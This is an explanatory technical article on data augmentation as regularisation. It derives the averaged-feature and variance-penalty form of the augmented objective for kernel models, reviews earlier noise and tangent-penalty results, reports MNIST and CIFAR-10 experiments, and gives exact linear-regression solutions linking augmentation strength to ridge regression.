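# Data augmentation as regularisation: how its strength shapes the fit and the invariances a model learns

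## What data augmentation is and why it might act as a regulariser

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on randomly transformed copies of its training examples, usually with the labels unchanged. It is standard in image recognition, where common transformations are shifts, flips, rotations and changes of colour, and engineers also use it for audio and text. The traditional explanation of its success is that it supplies more data. Another explanation, with roots in 1990s work on adding noise to a network's inputs, is that augmentation acts as regularisation, meaning that it discourages the model from fitting chance patterns in the training set. On this view, stronger transformations regularise the model more.

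### One photograph, 162 copies

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) uses a typical recipe for such images, which mirrors the picture left to right with probability 0.5 and then cuts out a random 32 by 32 window. Because the window is the same size as the picture, in practice a blank border is added before cropping. If the border is four pixels wide, the window has nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, which gives 81 crops, or 162 versions with the mirror images. Each time a photograph of a cat comes up in training, the program picks one of its versions at random and keeps the label "cat".

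Ordinary training looks for the weights $w$ (the model's adjustable numbers) that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how badly this output matches the label $y_i$. Augmentation replaces the loss on each example with its average over the transformed copies:

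$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T(x_i)}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(t),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

This is the augmented objective, in essentially the notation of *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2019). $T(x_i)$ is the distribution of copies of $x_i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. For the cat, this average is the plain mean of 162 losses. Programs almost never compute that mean, since using one random copy per step takes less computation, but Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting training step is correct on average for the augmented objective. So although the procedure is random, the augmented objective is a fixed function of the weights, and we can compare it with the original objective.

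Keeping an image's label after transforming it assumes that the transformation doesn't change the correct label, and whether that holds depends on the task. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but a mirrored handwritten 2 is no longer a 2. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes horizontal flips as suitable for CIFAR-10 but not for the handwritten digits in MNIST. Some popular methods, such as mixup, don't make this assumption. Mixup blends two images and blends their labels to match.

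### Overfitting, regularisation and weight decay

A model overfits when it reproduces peculiarities of its training examples, such as mislabelled images, that do not recur in new data. *Deep learning* (2021) uses "overfitting" literally, to mean fitting the data better than one should expect, and notes that many people also take it to mean that the model predicts poorly as a result. The distinction matters for overparameterised models, which have more adjustable weights than training examples, because they can fit every example exactly and may still predict well.

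Bias and variance are two sources of error on new data. If we repeated the training on many fresh training sets, bias would be the error that the average of the resulting models still made, and variance would be the scatter of the individual models around that average. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews the classical picture, in which the error of simple models comes mostly from bias and that of flexible models mostly from variance. In work on augmentation, "variance" also often means how much one trained model's output changes across transformed copies of one input. This is a different quantity, and a theory has to show how it affects the scatter between models.

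Regularisation has a narrow and a broad definition. The older, narrow one is a penalty term in the objective. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, prefer the broad one, which covers any supplementary technique that aims to make the model produce better results on the test set, and they count augmentation under it. This makes it almost trivially true that augmentation is a regulariser whenever it helps. The claim is more interesting under the narrow definition. Kukačka and colleagues write the objective as an error function plus a regularisation term that may depend on anything except the labels, so if augmentation is a regulariser in the narrow sense, the augmented objective should split into an error term and a label-free penalty.

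A penalty can favour some functions without ruling any out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts hard restrictions, which remove solutions, with soft ones, which favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. His example is a high-order polynomial with a heavier penalty on its higher-order coefficients. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, and can still fit a curve when they do not.

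Weight decay is the most familiar soft restriction. One version adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the objective, which is half the sum of the squared weights times a strength $\gamma$. The other shrinks the weights directly by a small fraction at every training step. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent but differ in optimisers with momentum, which keep a running total of past gradients. *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization* (2023) explains that the penalty's gradient enters this total, while direct shrinkage does not.

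### Stochastic gradient descent and its noise

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(w_t) + \xi_t\big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla L$ is the gradient over the whole training set, and $\xi_t$ is the gradient noise, the error from using a sample of that set. The noise averages to zero, and its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. With augmentation, the noise comes from the choice of both examples and transformations.

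Gradient noise is relevant here because it may regularise on its own. One hypothesis is that noisy steps push the weights towards flat solutions, where the weights can move some distance before the loss rises noticeably, and that such solutions predict better. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) examines a related effect, in which finite-size steps amount to adding a hidden penalty to the loss.

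### Feature maps, kernels and invariance

A feature map $\phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers. A model that is linear in those numbers, $f_w(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$, is much easier to analyse than a network. The kernel is the similarity between two inputs' features, $K(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$. With $\phi(x)=(x,x^2)$, for example, the kernel of 2 and 3 is $2\cdot3+4\cdot9=42$. Lavie and colleagues explain that in one limit of very wide layers, a network's weights barely move during training, and the network then behaves like a kernel model with a fixed kernel.

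A function $f$ is invariant to a transformation $g$ if $f(gx)=f(x)$. For example, a function that is invariant to mirroring gives the same output for a picture of a cat and its mirror image. A function is equivariant if its output changes in a matching way, as when a program that outlines the cat produces the mirrored outline for the mirrored picture. Convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image networks, are approximately equivariant to shifts by design.

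Much of the theory assumes that the transformations form a group, a set closed under composition and reversal. Flipping an image and leaving it alone form a group of two. The orbit of the cat photograph under this group, meaning all the versions the group can produce, consists of the photograph and its mirror image. Random crops do not form a group, because a crop discards the pixels outside its window and no later crop can restore them. Noise and masking (blanking out part of the input) are not symmetries of the data, so Chen and colleagues treat such methods separately from their own subject.

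### What "strength" refers to

Augmentation strength means how far the transformations move an example, and several different settings control it.

The most obvious aspect of augmentation strength is magnitude, such as the largest angle of a rotation, the width of a blanked-out square, or the variance of added noise. Some methods fix the magnitude and others vary it. *RangeAugment* (2022) draws the magnitude of each operation uniformly from an interval with adjustable endpoints. *TrivialAugment* (2021) draws a new magnitude for every image, a whole number from 0 to 30, and contrasts this with RandAugment, an earlier method that applies one chosen magnitude to all images.

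The probability of applying an operation is a separate setting from its magnitude. In the notation of *Faster AutoAugment* (2019), with probability $p$ an image $X$ becomes $O(X;\mu)$, the result of operation $O$ at magnitude $\mu$, and otherwise it stays unchanged. One AutoAugment recipe shears the image with probability 0.9 at magnitude 7 out of 10, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8, so 72 per cent of the copies undergo both operations and 2 per cent undergo neither. Inversion has no magnitude, so only its probability can be adjusted.

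The third setting is the number of transformations applied in sequence. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) use only two settings, this number, $N$, and a magnitude, $M$, shared by all transformations. Each transformation is drawn at random from a list of 14, so $N=2$ allows 196 ordered pairs. They describe increasing either $N$ or $M$ as raising "regularization strength".

The probability and size of a transformation are not interchangeable. Rotating every image by 10 degrees, left or right at random, gives the angle a variance of 100 square degrees. Rotating one image in four by 20 degrees, again in a random direction, gives the same variance but leaves three quarters of the images unchanged. The two recipes are equivalent under a theory in which only the variance counts, but they might affect a trained network differently. For flips, the variance is largest when the probability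 is one half. It falls to zero at probability one, where every copy is a mirror image, so flipping more often does not always mean more augmentation in the sense the theory uses.

The number of augmented copies of each example is separate from augmentation strength. Standard practice puts one copy of each image in a batch. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, call the number of copies in a batch the augmentation multiplicity. Raising it reduces the gradient noise that comes from the transformations without changing the augmented objective. The copies can be prepared as a fixed set before training or drawn anew throughout. A fixed set replaces the average over all transformations with an average over a few, and *Data Augmentation* (2026) studies when a random subset of a group can replace the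 whole group.

### Three accounts of why it helps

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) separates three possible mechanisms. Augmentation may act as extra data, impose invariance, or add randomness to training. Randomness is one way augmentation could regularise a model; penalties implicit in the augmented objective are another.

If augmentation works by supplying extra data, a transformed copy is an imperfect substitute for a new photograph, since 162 versions of one cat carry less information than photographs of 162 cats. The benefit should shrink as real examples accumulate. Stronger augmentation should help only while the copies still resemble data the model will encounter, and a flexible architecture, which needs more examples, should gain more than one already tailored to the task. Masked and blended images are hard to explain this way. Lin,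 Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, object that such methods greatly alter the data distribution yet are still widely used.

On the invariance account, augmentation helps only by making a model give equal outputs for equivalent inputs. A network with that invariance built in should therefore do as well without augmentation as an ordinary network does with it, and augmenting its data with the same transformations should add nothing. Strength should matter only through the range of transformations covered. Rotations, for example, should span the angles at which the label stays the same, and going further should bring no gain. Transformations unrelated to any symmetry of the task should be useless. The account leaves open how invariant the trained model becomes, because the usual procedure encourages invariance only implicitly, as Botev,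 Bauer and De (2022) note in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*.

According to the regularisation account, augmentation penalises some ways of fitting the training set more than others. In the simplest case, squared error, the average loss over the augmented copies of an example equals the squared error of the average output plus a penalty equal to the variance of the outputs. Such a penalty should have a best strength, because too little lets the model fit accidents of the training set and too much stops it from fitting the real pattern. The best strength should depend on the size of the dataset and of the model, and other regularisers such as weight decay should partly substitute for augmentation. A network with built-in invariance could still benefit from augmentation with unrelated transformations. If the benefit comes from gradient noise instead,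 it should fade as the number of copies per batch rises, whereas the effect of a penalty in the objective would remain.

These accounts are hard to tell apart because they overlap. Penalising variation across augmented copies also encourages invariance, and Dao and colleagues attribute the gain to both invariance and reduced complexity. A benefit that shrinks as the training set grows is equally consistent with augmentation acting as extra data or as a regulariser. Cases where the predictions conflict are more informative, such as an invariant network that still gains from augmentation, or a strong transformation that helps although its copies look nothing like real images.

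Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Derivations for kernel models identify the terms of the augmented objective. Exact solutions for linear regression, a model far simpler than a network, give the error as a function of augmentation strength. Proofs about neural networks establish when augmented training must end in exact invariance, though real training may not meet their conditions. Other experiments measure accuracy using real networks and real images. Because accuracy alone doesn't explain the mechanism, other researchers measure how much trained networks' outputs change when the inputs are transformed. The remaining experiments compare augmentation with weight decay, or combine the two, and vary the number of copies per batch to separate the effect of the changed objective from that of the added noise.

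## Derivation for kernel models: averaged features plus a variance penalty

If augmentation acts as a regulariser, the augmented objective should contain a penalty. We can write that penalty down for kernel models, whose feature map $\phi$ stays fixed while training adjusts the weights $w$. Dao and colleagues derived it for a smooth convex loss, whose graph never bends downwards. Their derivation allows any distribution of transformed copies, so the transformations need not form a group.

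### Expanding the augmented objective

Take one training example $x$ with label $y$, and let $t$ be a random copy of it. The model's output $w^\top\phi(t)$ varies from copy to copy. Write $\psi(x)$ for the average feature vector of the copies:

$$\psi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T(x)}\big[\phi(t)\big]$$

Because the model is linear in its features, its average output over the copies is $w^\top\psi(x)$. Taylor's theorem expresses the loss on any single copy in terms of the loss at this average output:

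$$\ell\big(w^\top\phi(t),y\big)=\ell\big(w^\top\psi(x),y\big)+\ell'\,w^\top\big(\phi(t)-\psi(x)\big)+\tfrac12\,\ell''(\zeta_t)\,\Big(w^\top\big(\phi(t)-\psi(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss at the average output, $\ell''$ is its curvature, and $\zeta_t$ is some number between the average output and the output on copy $t$. Averaging over the copies removes the slope term, because deviations from the average themselves average to zero. This is why the expansion is around $\psi(x)$ and not around $\phi(x)$, the features of the untransformed image. If it were around $\phi(x)$, a slope term would remain whenever the copies' average features differed from the original's.

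To first order, then, only the loss at the average output remains. Over the whole training set it gives

$$\hat g(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(w^\top\psi(x_i),y_i\big)$$

This is ordinary training with the same loss and no randomness, except that $\psi$ has taken the place of $\phi$. A new feature map means a new kernel:

$$\bar K(x,x')=\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')=\iint T(x,u)\,K(u,u')\,T(x',u')\,du\,du'$$

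$T(x,u)$ is the probability density of turning image $x$ into copy $u$. If we arrange these values in a matrix $T$, with a row for each image and a column for each possible copy, the new kernel is $TKT^\top$. The similarity of two images becomes the average similarity between all the copies of one and all the copies of the other. Two pictures of the same cat, one shifted a few pixels to the left, may match poorly pixel by pixel, but they are much more similar under $TKT^\top$ because many of their shifted copies coincide.

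The curvature term does not cancel, because squares cannot be negative. If the outputs on the copies stay close to their average, we can evaluate the curvature at the average output, which gives the second-order approximation:

$$g(w)\approx\hat g(w)+\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell''\big(w^\top\psi(x_i)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}_{t\sim T(x_i)}\big(w^\top\phi(t)\big)$$

The added sum is the variance penalty. For each example the variance equals $w^\top C_i w$, where $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the features over the copies of $x_i$. The penalty is therefore quadratic in the weights, like weight decay. But weight decay penalises every direction in weight space with the same strength $\gamma$, whereas the variance penalty penalises only combinations of features that the transformations change, and most strongly those they change most.

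Some of this holds without any approximation. Since the loss is convex, $\hat g(w)$ never exceeds $g(w)$, so the gap between them is always a penalty. If the curvature of the loss always lies between positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the gap lies between $\alpha/2$ and $\beta/2$ times the average output variance. Dao and colleagues also bound the distance between the weights that minimise $\hat g$ and those that minimise $g$. That bound requires the averaged features of the training set to span every direction in weight space. Because $n$ examples can span at most $n$ directions, the bound is uninformative for an overparameterised model.

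### Squared loss and logistic loss

The squared loss $(\hat y-y)^2$, where $\hat y$ is the model's output, has curvature 2 everywhere. Evaluating the curvature in the wrong place then does no harm, and the split is exact for transformations of any size:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(w^\top\phi(t)-y\big)^2\Big]=\big(w^\top\psi(x)-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_t\big(w^\top\phi(t)\big)$$

The identity holds for the outputs of any model. For a kernel model, the average output is linear in $w$ and the variance is quadratic in $w$, with coefficients that stay fixed during training. Minimising the sum is then a regression problem with a closed-form solution.

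The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\hat y})$ for labels $y=\pm1$, is standard for two-class problems. Its curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p=1/(1+e^{-\hat y})$ is the probability the model assigns to the positive class. This curvature weights each example's variance in the penalty, and it is 0.25 when $p=0.5$, 0.09 when $p=0.9$ and just under 0.01 when $p=0.99$. At a fixed augmentation strength, the penalty is therefore much larger for an uncertain model than for a confident one that varies equally. Dao and colleagues write the same curvature as $\frac14\mathrm{sech}^2(\hat y/2)$. The factor $1/4n$ in front of the resulting penalty in their appendix should be $1/8n$.

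For both losses, the curvature does not depend on the label. In the logistic loss, the label appears only in a term that is linear in the output, and this term contributes nothing to the gap between $g$ and $\hat g$. The gap is therefore exactly label-free, and only its expression as a weighted variance is approximate. The objective comes close to the narrow definition of regularisation from Kukačka and colleagues, an error term plus a penalty that ignores the labels. But the error term uses $\psi(x_i)$ in place of $\phi(x_i)$, and the effect of that substitution depends on the labels. For squared loss, it changes the objective by $-2y\,w^\top(\psi(x)-\phi(x))$, among other terms. So "regularization is only part of the story", as Dao and colleagues put it, because augmentation in a kernel model also alters the training set.

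### A two-pixel image

The smallest useful example is an image with two pixels, $(a,b)$, that the program flips to $(b,a)$ with probability $p$ (from here to the end of the example, $p$ is the flip probability). The features are the pixels themselves. The output is $w_1a+w_2b$ on the original and $w_1b+w_2a$ on the flipped copy, and the two differ by $(a-b)(w_1-w_2)$. A quantity that takes one of two values, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, has variance $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference of the values. For squared loss the penalty is therefore

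$$p(1-p)\,(a-b)^2\,(w_1-w_2)^2$$

For the image $(3,1)$, the variance penalty is $0.36\,(w_1-w_2)^2$ at $p=0.1$ and $(w_1-w_2)^2$ at $p=0.5$. The sum $w_1+w_2$ is not penalised, since flipping does not affect its contribution to the output. The average image moves from $(3,1)$ to $(2.8,1.2)$ at $p=0.1$ and to $(2,2)$ at $p=0.5$, where the left-right difference disappears.

Suppose the training set holds $(3,1)$ with label 4 and $(1,3)$ with label 2. Without augmentation, the weights $(1.25,\,0.25)$ fit both examples exactly, and $w_1-w_2=1$. With flips at $p=0.1$, minimising the full augmented objective gives $w_1-w_2=0.8$. Keeping the averaged images but dropping the penalty gives 1.25, which is further from invariance than no augmentation, because averaging brings the two examples closer together and fitting their labels then requires a larger weight difference. Keeping the penalty but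 using the original images gives about 0.74, an overcorrection. At $p=0.5$ the full objective gives exactly zero, so the model is flip-invariant.

The flip probability matters here only because the labels conflict with flip invariance. If the training set contained just $(3,1)$ with label 4, the weights $(1,1)$ would fit the image and its flipped copy perfectly, and any flip probability strictly between 0 and 1 would give those weights. We can't tell from the algebra whether the labels 4 and 2 differ by an accident of the sample or because of a real effect of left and right. Shrinking $w_1-w_2$ is good regularisation if the difference is accidental, but it harms the fit if the effect is real.

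### Earlier derivations

The penalty predates its kernel version. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) studied networks whose inputs receive random noise during training. He assumed that the noise was small, with zero mean and variance $\eta^2$, and uncorrelated between inputs. By expanding the network $f$ in powers of the noise, he found that the squared error gains two terms, both multiplied by $\eta^2$. The first is half the squared slope of $f$ with respect to its inputs. The second is proportional to the fitting error times the second derivative of $f$, and is unsuitable as a penalty because it can be negative without limit.

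Bishop's contribution was a reason to drop the troublesome part. With a very large dataset and a flexible enough network, the best fit equals the average label for each input, plus a correction of order $\eta^2$. The fitting error then averages out and the term vanishes to the order of the calculation. What remains,

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla_x f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

is a Tikhonov penalty, the classical kind that penalises the derivatives of a function in order to keep it smooth. The term he discarded is feature averaging in another form. Noise shifts the average feature $\psi(x)$ away from $\phi(x)$ by an amount proportional to the second derivative of $\phi$, and a squared loss on the shifted features reproduces the product of error and second derivative. So the kernel derivation keeps a term that Bishop could neglect only with plentiful data and a flexible model. Bishop also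 treated the cross-entropy loss, the general form of the logistic one, and found the squared slope of the output probability divided by $p(1-p)$. Rewritten for the raw output before its conversion into a probability, this is the squared slope times $p(1-p)$, the same confidence weight as above.

Noise moves an image in every direction in pixel space, whereas a rotation moves it along a curve. A few years earlier, in *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues had penalised the network's squared slope along the tangent vector, which is the direction of that curve at the original image. They assumed differentiable transformations and sought invariance only to small ones. In one experiment, they fitted a function with three flat stretches, using either nine training points that covered the stretches or three points plus the slope penalty. Training stabilised after 1,300 passes through the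 data with the penalty and after 8,000 with the extra points. They attributed part of the difference to how strongly each method can enforce invariance. The user can make the penalty's coefficient very large. With distorted examples, the user can adjust only the size of the distortion, and cannot increase it far because the right answer is invariant only under small distortions.

Leen's *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* connects the two approaches. It shows that, for squared error, training on transformed examples is equivalent to training on the originals with two added terms. The first is the average squared change in the output, and the second measures the correlation between that change and the fitting error. The correlation is zero if the model is already invariant or equals the average label. When the transformations are small and the model is unbiased,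 the result is the tangent penalty, with a coefficient equal to the variance of the transformation's parameter, such as the rotation angle. Doubling the range of angles therefore quadruples the penalty. Bishop's result is the special case in which the transformation shifts the input by a random vector.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, instead used generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They assumed noise that leaves the average input unchanged, so that $\psi(x)=\phi(x)$ and feature averaging has no effect. The noisy objective is then the original loss plus a penalty that does not depend on the labels. To second order, this penalty is half the curvature-weighted variance. Because it needs no labels, they could estimate it partly from unlabelled text. This raised accuracy on five of six document-classification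 tasks, for example from 88.7 to 89.2 per cent on a set of film reviews, and lowered it on the sixth.

Their main example was dropout, which sets each feature to zero with probability $\delta$ and divides the survivors by $1-\delta$. For logistic regression the penalty on a weight $w_j$ is

$$\frac12\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

(They add the losses over examples instead of averaging them.) A feature that is usually zero is penalised only on the examples where it appears, and only lightly there if the model is confident. This favours rare but informative features, which weight decay treats like any others. In a simulation with 50 informative features, each active 4 per cent of the time, and 1,000 irrelevant ones, dropout correctly classified 73 per cent of the examples with active informative features, against 66 per cent for weight decay. Over all examples,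 the figures were 55 and 53 per cent.

More recently, Balestriero, Misra and LeCun extended the exact case in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*. They calculated the average image and the pixel covariance for real transformations such as rotation, shear, zoom and translation, which gives an explicit formula for the squared-loss split in a linear model. The number of independent directions in pixel space with non-zero variance grew in proportion to the amplitude of the transformation, so stronger augmentation penalises more combinations of weights and penalises them harder. They also trained linear classifiers directly on the formula, which amounts to using infinitely many augmented copies of each image. With 100 handwritten digits and mild transformations, this reached 55.8 per cent accuracy, against 45.8 per cent for ten fixed copies of each image. With 10,000 digits, both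 methods reached about 80.9 per cent. The formula uses the average over all transformations, which a few copies of a few images estimate poorly.

Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, state the squared-loss split for any network that trains only its last layer. They also let the augmentation change the label, which adds a third term, the covariance between the transformed features and the transformed label. With such augmentations, the extra terms depend on the labels.

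One of their examples, random masking without dropout's rescaling, also shows that the size of the penalty is a misleading measure of strength. If masking blanks each pixel with probability $\delta$ and leaves the others alone, the coefficient on $x_j^2w_j^2$ in the squared-loss penalty is $\delta(1-\delta)$. With dropout's rescaling it is $\delta/(1-\delta)$. At $\delta=0.9$ these are 0.09 and 9, yet the two procedures are equivalent in a linear model, because multiplying the weights by ten converts one into the other. The coefficients differ because plain masking dims the average image to a tenth of its brightness, while dropout leaves it unchanged.

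### A kernel from nearest neighbours

In their other theoretical result, Dao and colleagues derive a kernel without starting from a kernel model. They describe augmentation as a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. Each step either applies a randomly chosen transformation to the current image or jumps back to a random training example, which keeps the copies from drifting too far. After many steps, a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new image by majority vote among the $k$ most similar copies. In the limit of infinitely many copies and neighbours, it picks the label that the process visits most often at that image. If the transformations are reversible (going from one image to another is as likely as going back, or can be made so), this label is the sign of $\sum_i y_i\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$, which is a kernel classifier. The kernel depends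 only on the transformations and their rates. When the only transformation is Gaussian noise, the kernel is close to a Gaussian whose width depends on the noise variance, so augmentation strength determines how far a training example's influence extends. However, the paper's error bound shrinks very slowly towards this limit, as $N^{-1/(2+d)}$ for $N$ copies of images with $d$ pixels. For MNIST digits, with 784 pixels, a million times as many copies would shrink it by less than 2 per cent. The theorem gives a reason to study kernel models, but no evidence that the variance penalty describes real training.

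### Checks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dao and colleagues tested these approximations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, random crops and blurring. One set of features was a fixed list of 10,000 random features that approximates a standard distance-based kernel. The other was learned during training by LeNet, a small convolutional network first designed for reading digits. For each set, they trained models with the true augmented objective, with averaged features only, with the original features plus the variance penalty, with averaged features plus the variance penalty, and without augmentation. They then compared each model's predictions on test images with those of the model trained on the true objective.

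Combining averaged features with the variance penalty gave the closest match to the truly augmented model. On MNIST, the disagreement was 6 to 9 times lower than with the variance penalty alone, which earlier work on convolutional networks had used as an approximation. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen, since there too the penalty without averaging gives the wrong weights. The match also held steady throughout training. These checks of the algebra used mild transformations. They show that the two-part objective approximates the true augmented objective well, but not which part improves accuracy.

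An accuracy experiment tests the averaging more directly. For rotations, one can average the random features over 16 sampled angles without rotating any images, then train an ordinary classifier once on the averages. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs, with rotations of up to 15 degrees in training.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
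| No augmentation | 96.1% | 34 s | 39.4% | 51 s |
| Rotated copies | 97.6% | 220 s | 45.3% | 291 s |
| Averaged features | 97.6% | 54 s | 45.2% | 124 s |

Averaging recovered essentially the whole gain, in a quarter of the time on MNIST and less than half on CIFAR-10. Two details of the design favour averaging. The researchers also rotated the test images, by up to 15 degrees on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10, which makes rotation invariance more valuable than on the standard test sets. The averaged-feature model also averages at test time, while an ordinary augmented model processes each test image once. Results on a third dataset, of 1,506 mammograms, were 57.3, 59.4 and 58.8 per cent in the same order, with standard deviations of three to seven points, too noisy to rank the methods.

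The averaged kernel can also help to choose transformations before training. The researchers measured how well $TKT^\top$ agrees with a kernel that equals 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. Across rotation, blur, flips, brightness and contrast, higher agreement tended to go with higher accuracy, for both LeNet and the fixed features. On MNIST, agreement distinguished rotations, which help, from flips, which don't. This evidence is suggestive at best because the researchers tested so few transformations, but the extra-data account does not predict this relationship.

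With LeNet, by contrast, training on averaged features alone gave nearly the same model as training without augmentation. Dao and colleagues suggest that the variance penalty may dominate when a model learns its features. A possible reason, based on Bishop's argument, is that averaging changes the objective in proportion to the fitting error, which a flexible model reduces, whereas output variance is still penalised even when the average output is perfect. The regularisation account would then fit networks better than kernel models. However, the evidence comes from one small network and mild transformations, and the experiment did not test Bishop's explanation.

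### Where the derivation weakens

Derivations differ in how small the transformations must be. Those of Bishop, Leen and the tangent-vector work need the model's output to be nearly linear along the transformation. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) expands a network's output to one order higher, but its result still holds only for small displacements. Leen warned against raising the variance of the distortions to strengthen the penalty, because the terms he neglected grow with the square of that variance. For a kernel model with squared loss, the split into averaged features and a variance penalty is exact for transformations of any size, however nonlinear the feature map. The penalty then depends on more than the variance of the rotation angle. Frequent small rotations and rare large ones with the same variance are equivalent in Leen's approximation but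 generally give different feature covariances.

With logistic loss, large transformations can make the variance formula inaccurate even for fixed features. Wager and colleagues found the formula generally accurate, but too high for predictions near $p=0.5$ and too low for very confident ones. The underestimate can be drastic. If a model outputs 6 on half the copies of an image and $-2$ on the other half, the average output is 2, the exact penalty is 0.94 and the formula gives 0.84. Tripling all the weights raises the exact penalty to 3.0, because half the copies are now confidently on the wrong side, but lowers the formula's value to 0.18, because the average output rises to 6. Making predictions more confident shrinks the exact penalty only if all the copies fall on the same side of the decision boundary, and strong augmentation pushes some of them across it.

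An augmentation can also change the correct label. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition*, point out that a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, so full rotation invariance is undesirable for digits. With squared loss, the derivation remains exact for a rotation of 180 degrees, but the variance penalty would then push the model to confuse the two digits.

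Networks are harder to analyse this way because, although the logistic and squared losses are convex in the output, a network's output is not linear in its weights or hidden features. Dao and colleagues extend the expansion to features at an intermediate layer, where the curvature is that of the loss and all the later layers combined. This curvature can be negative in some directions, where variation among the copies lowers the objective instead of raising it. They acknowledge that the theory does not hold exactly for such objectives. Averaging the features at a suitable layer of LeNet still kept 92 per cent of the accuracy gain while reducing computation by 30 per cent. Averaging at the input, which amounts to training on a blurred image, could lose nearly all of the gain. Non-convexity also means that training on two closely matching objectives can lead to different weights. Leen made a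 similar reservation about his own result, which shows that the two methods have the same best weights but does not establish how training reaches them.

The most serious gap is that networks learn their features. In a kernel model, the covariance matrices $C_i$ are constants, so the only way to reduce output variance is to move weight away from the features that the transformations disturb, which makes the model fit the data less well. A network can instead learn features that the transformations don't disturb, which lowers the penalty without making the last layer fit worse. Dao and colleagues saw signs of this in a deeper network, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how much each layer's features changed under an augmentation, with and without that augmentation in training. Augmented training made the features more stable in all but the first one or two layers, with the steepest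 changes in the first block of layers and at the final pooling step. So the matrix that sets the strength of the penalty changes during training, and the kernel formula gives its value at only one moment. The exception is very wide networks that behave like kernel models, where the derivation applies almost unchanged.

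## Exact solutions for linear regression: how strength trades bias against variance

The derivation for kernel models gives the penalty that augmentation adds, but doesn't show whether that penalty improves predictions on new data. We can answer that question for linear regression with squared loss, because the trained weights have an exact formula from which we can calculate the error on new data as a function of augmentation strength.

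### The trained weights in one formula

Put the $n$ training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column for each of $d$ features, and put the labels in a vector $y$. Suppose first that the copies of each input average out to the input itself, as they do when the augmentation adds zero-mean noise. The exact split into an error term and a variance penalty then becomes, in the form that Lin and colleagues use,

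$$\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+n\,w^\top C\,w$$

Here $C$ is the augmentation covariance, the average over the training set of the covariance matrices $C_i$ of each example's copies. Its diagonal entries measure how hard the augmentation shakes each feature, and its off-diagonal entries measure how far it shakes two features together. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+nC)^{-1}X^\top y$$

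With $C=0$ this is ordinary least squares, provided that $X^\top X$ has an inverse, which requires at least as many examples as features.

Augmented training is equivalent to ridge regression on rescaled data. Ridge regression is least squares with an added penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, the penalty used in weight decay. With new weights $v=C^{1/2}w$ and new data $\tilde X=XC^{-1/2}$, the predictions do not change, because $\tilde Xv=Xw$, and the penalty $n\,w^\top Cw$ becomes $n\lVert v\rVert^2$. This is ridge regression on $\tilde X$ with $\lambda=n$. When $C$ is diagonal, the rescaling divides each feature by the standard deviation of the jitter that augmentation gives it. Features with more jitter are scaled down more, so they need larger weights to affect the output, and ridge penalises large weights.

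Lin and colleagues therefore describe augmentation as a combination of ridge regression and a change in the data's spectrum, the list of its variances along its principal directions. The rescaling turns the data covariance $\Sigma$ into $C^{-1/2}\Sigma C^{-1/2}$. Multiplying $C$ by a constant keeps the relative sizes of these variances and changes only the strength of the ridge penalty, whereas changing the pattern of $C$ changes which directions the penalty shrinks most. The ridge part can harm generalisation too, although Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that it always helps and that only the spectral part can do harm. Adding equal noise to every feature has no pattern, yet enough of it shrinks every weight almost to zero. Some overparameterised problems do best with a slightly negative ridge penalty, which augmentation cannot supply because variances are never negative.

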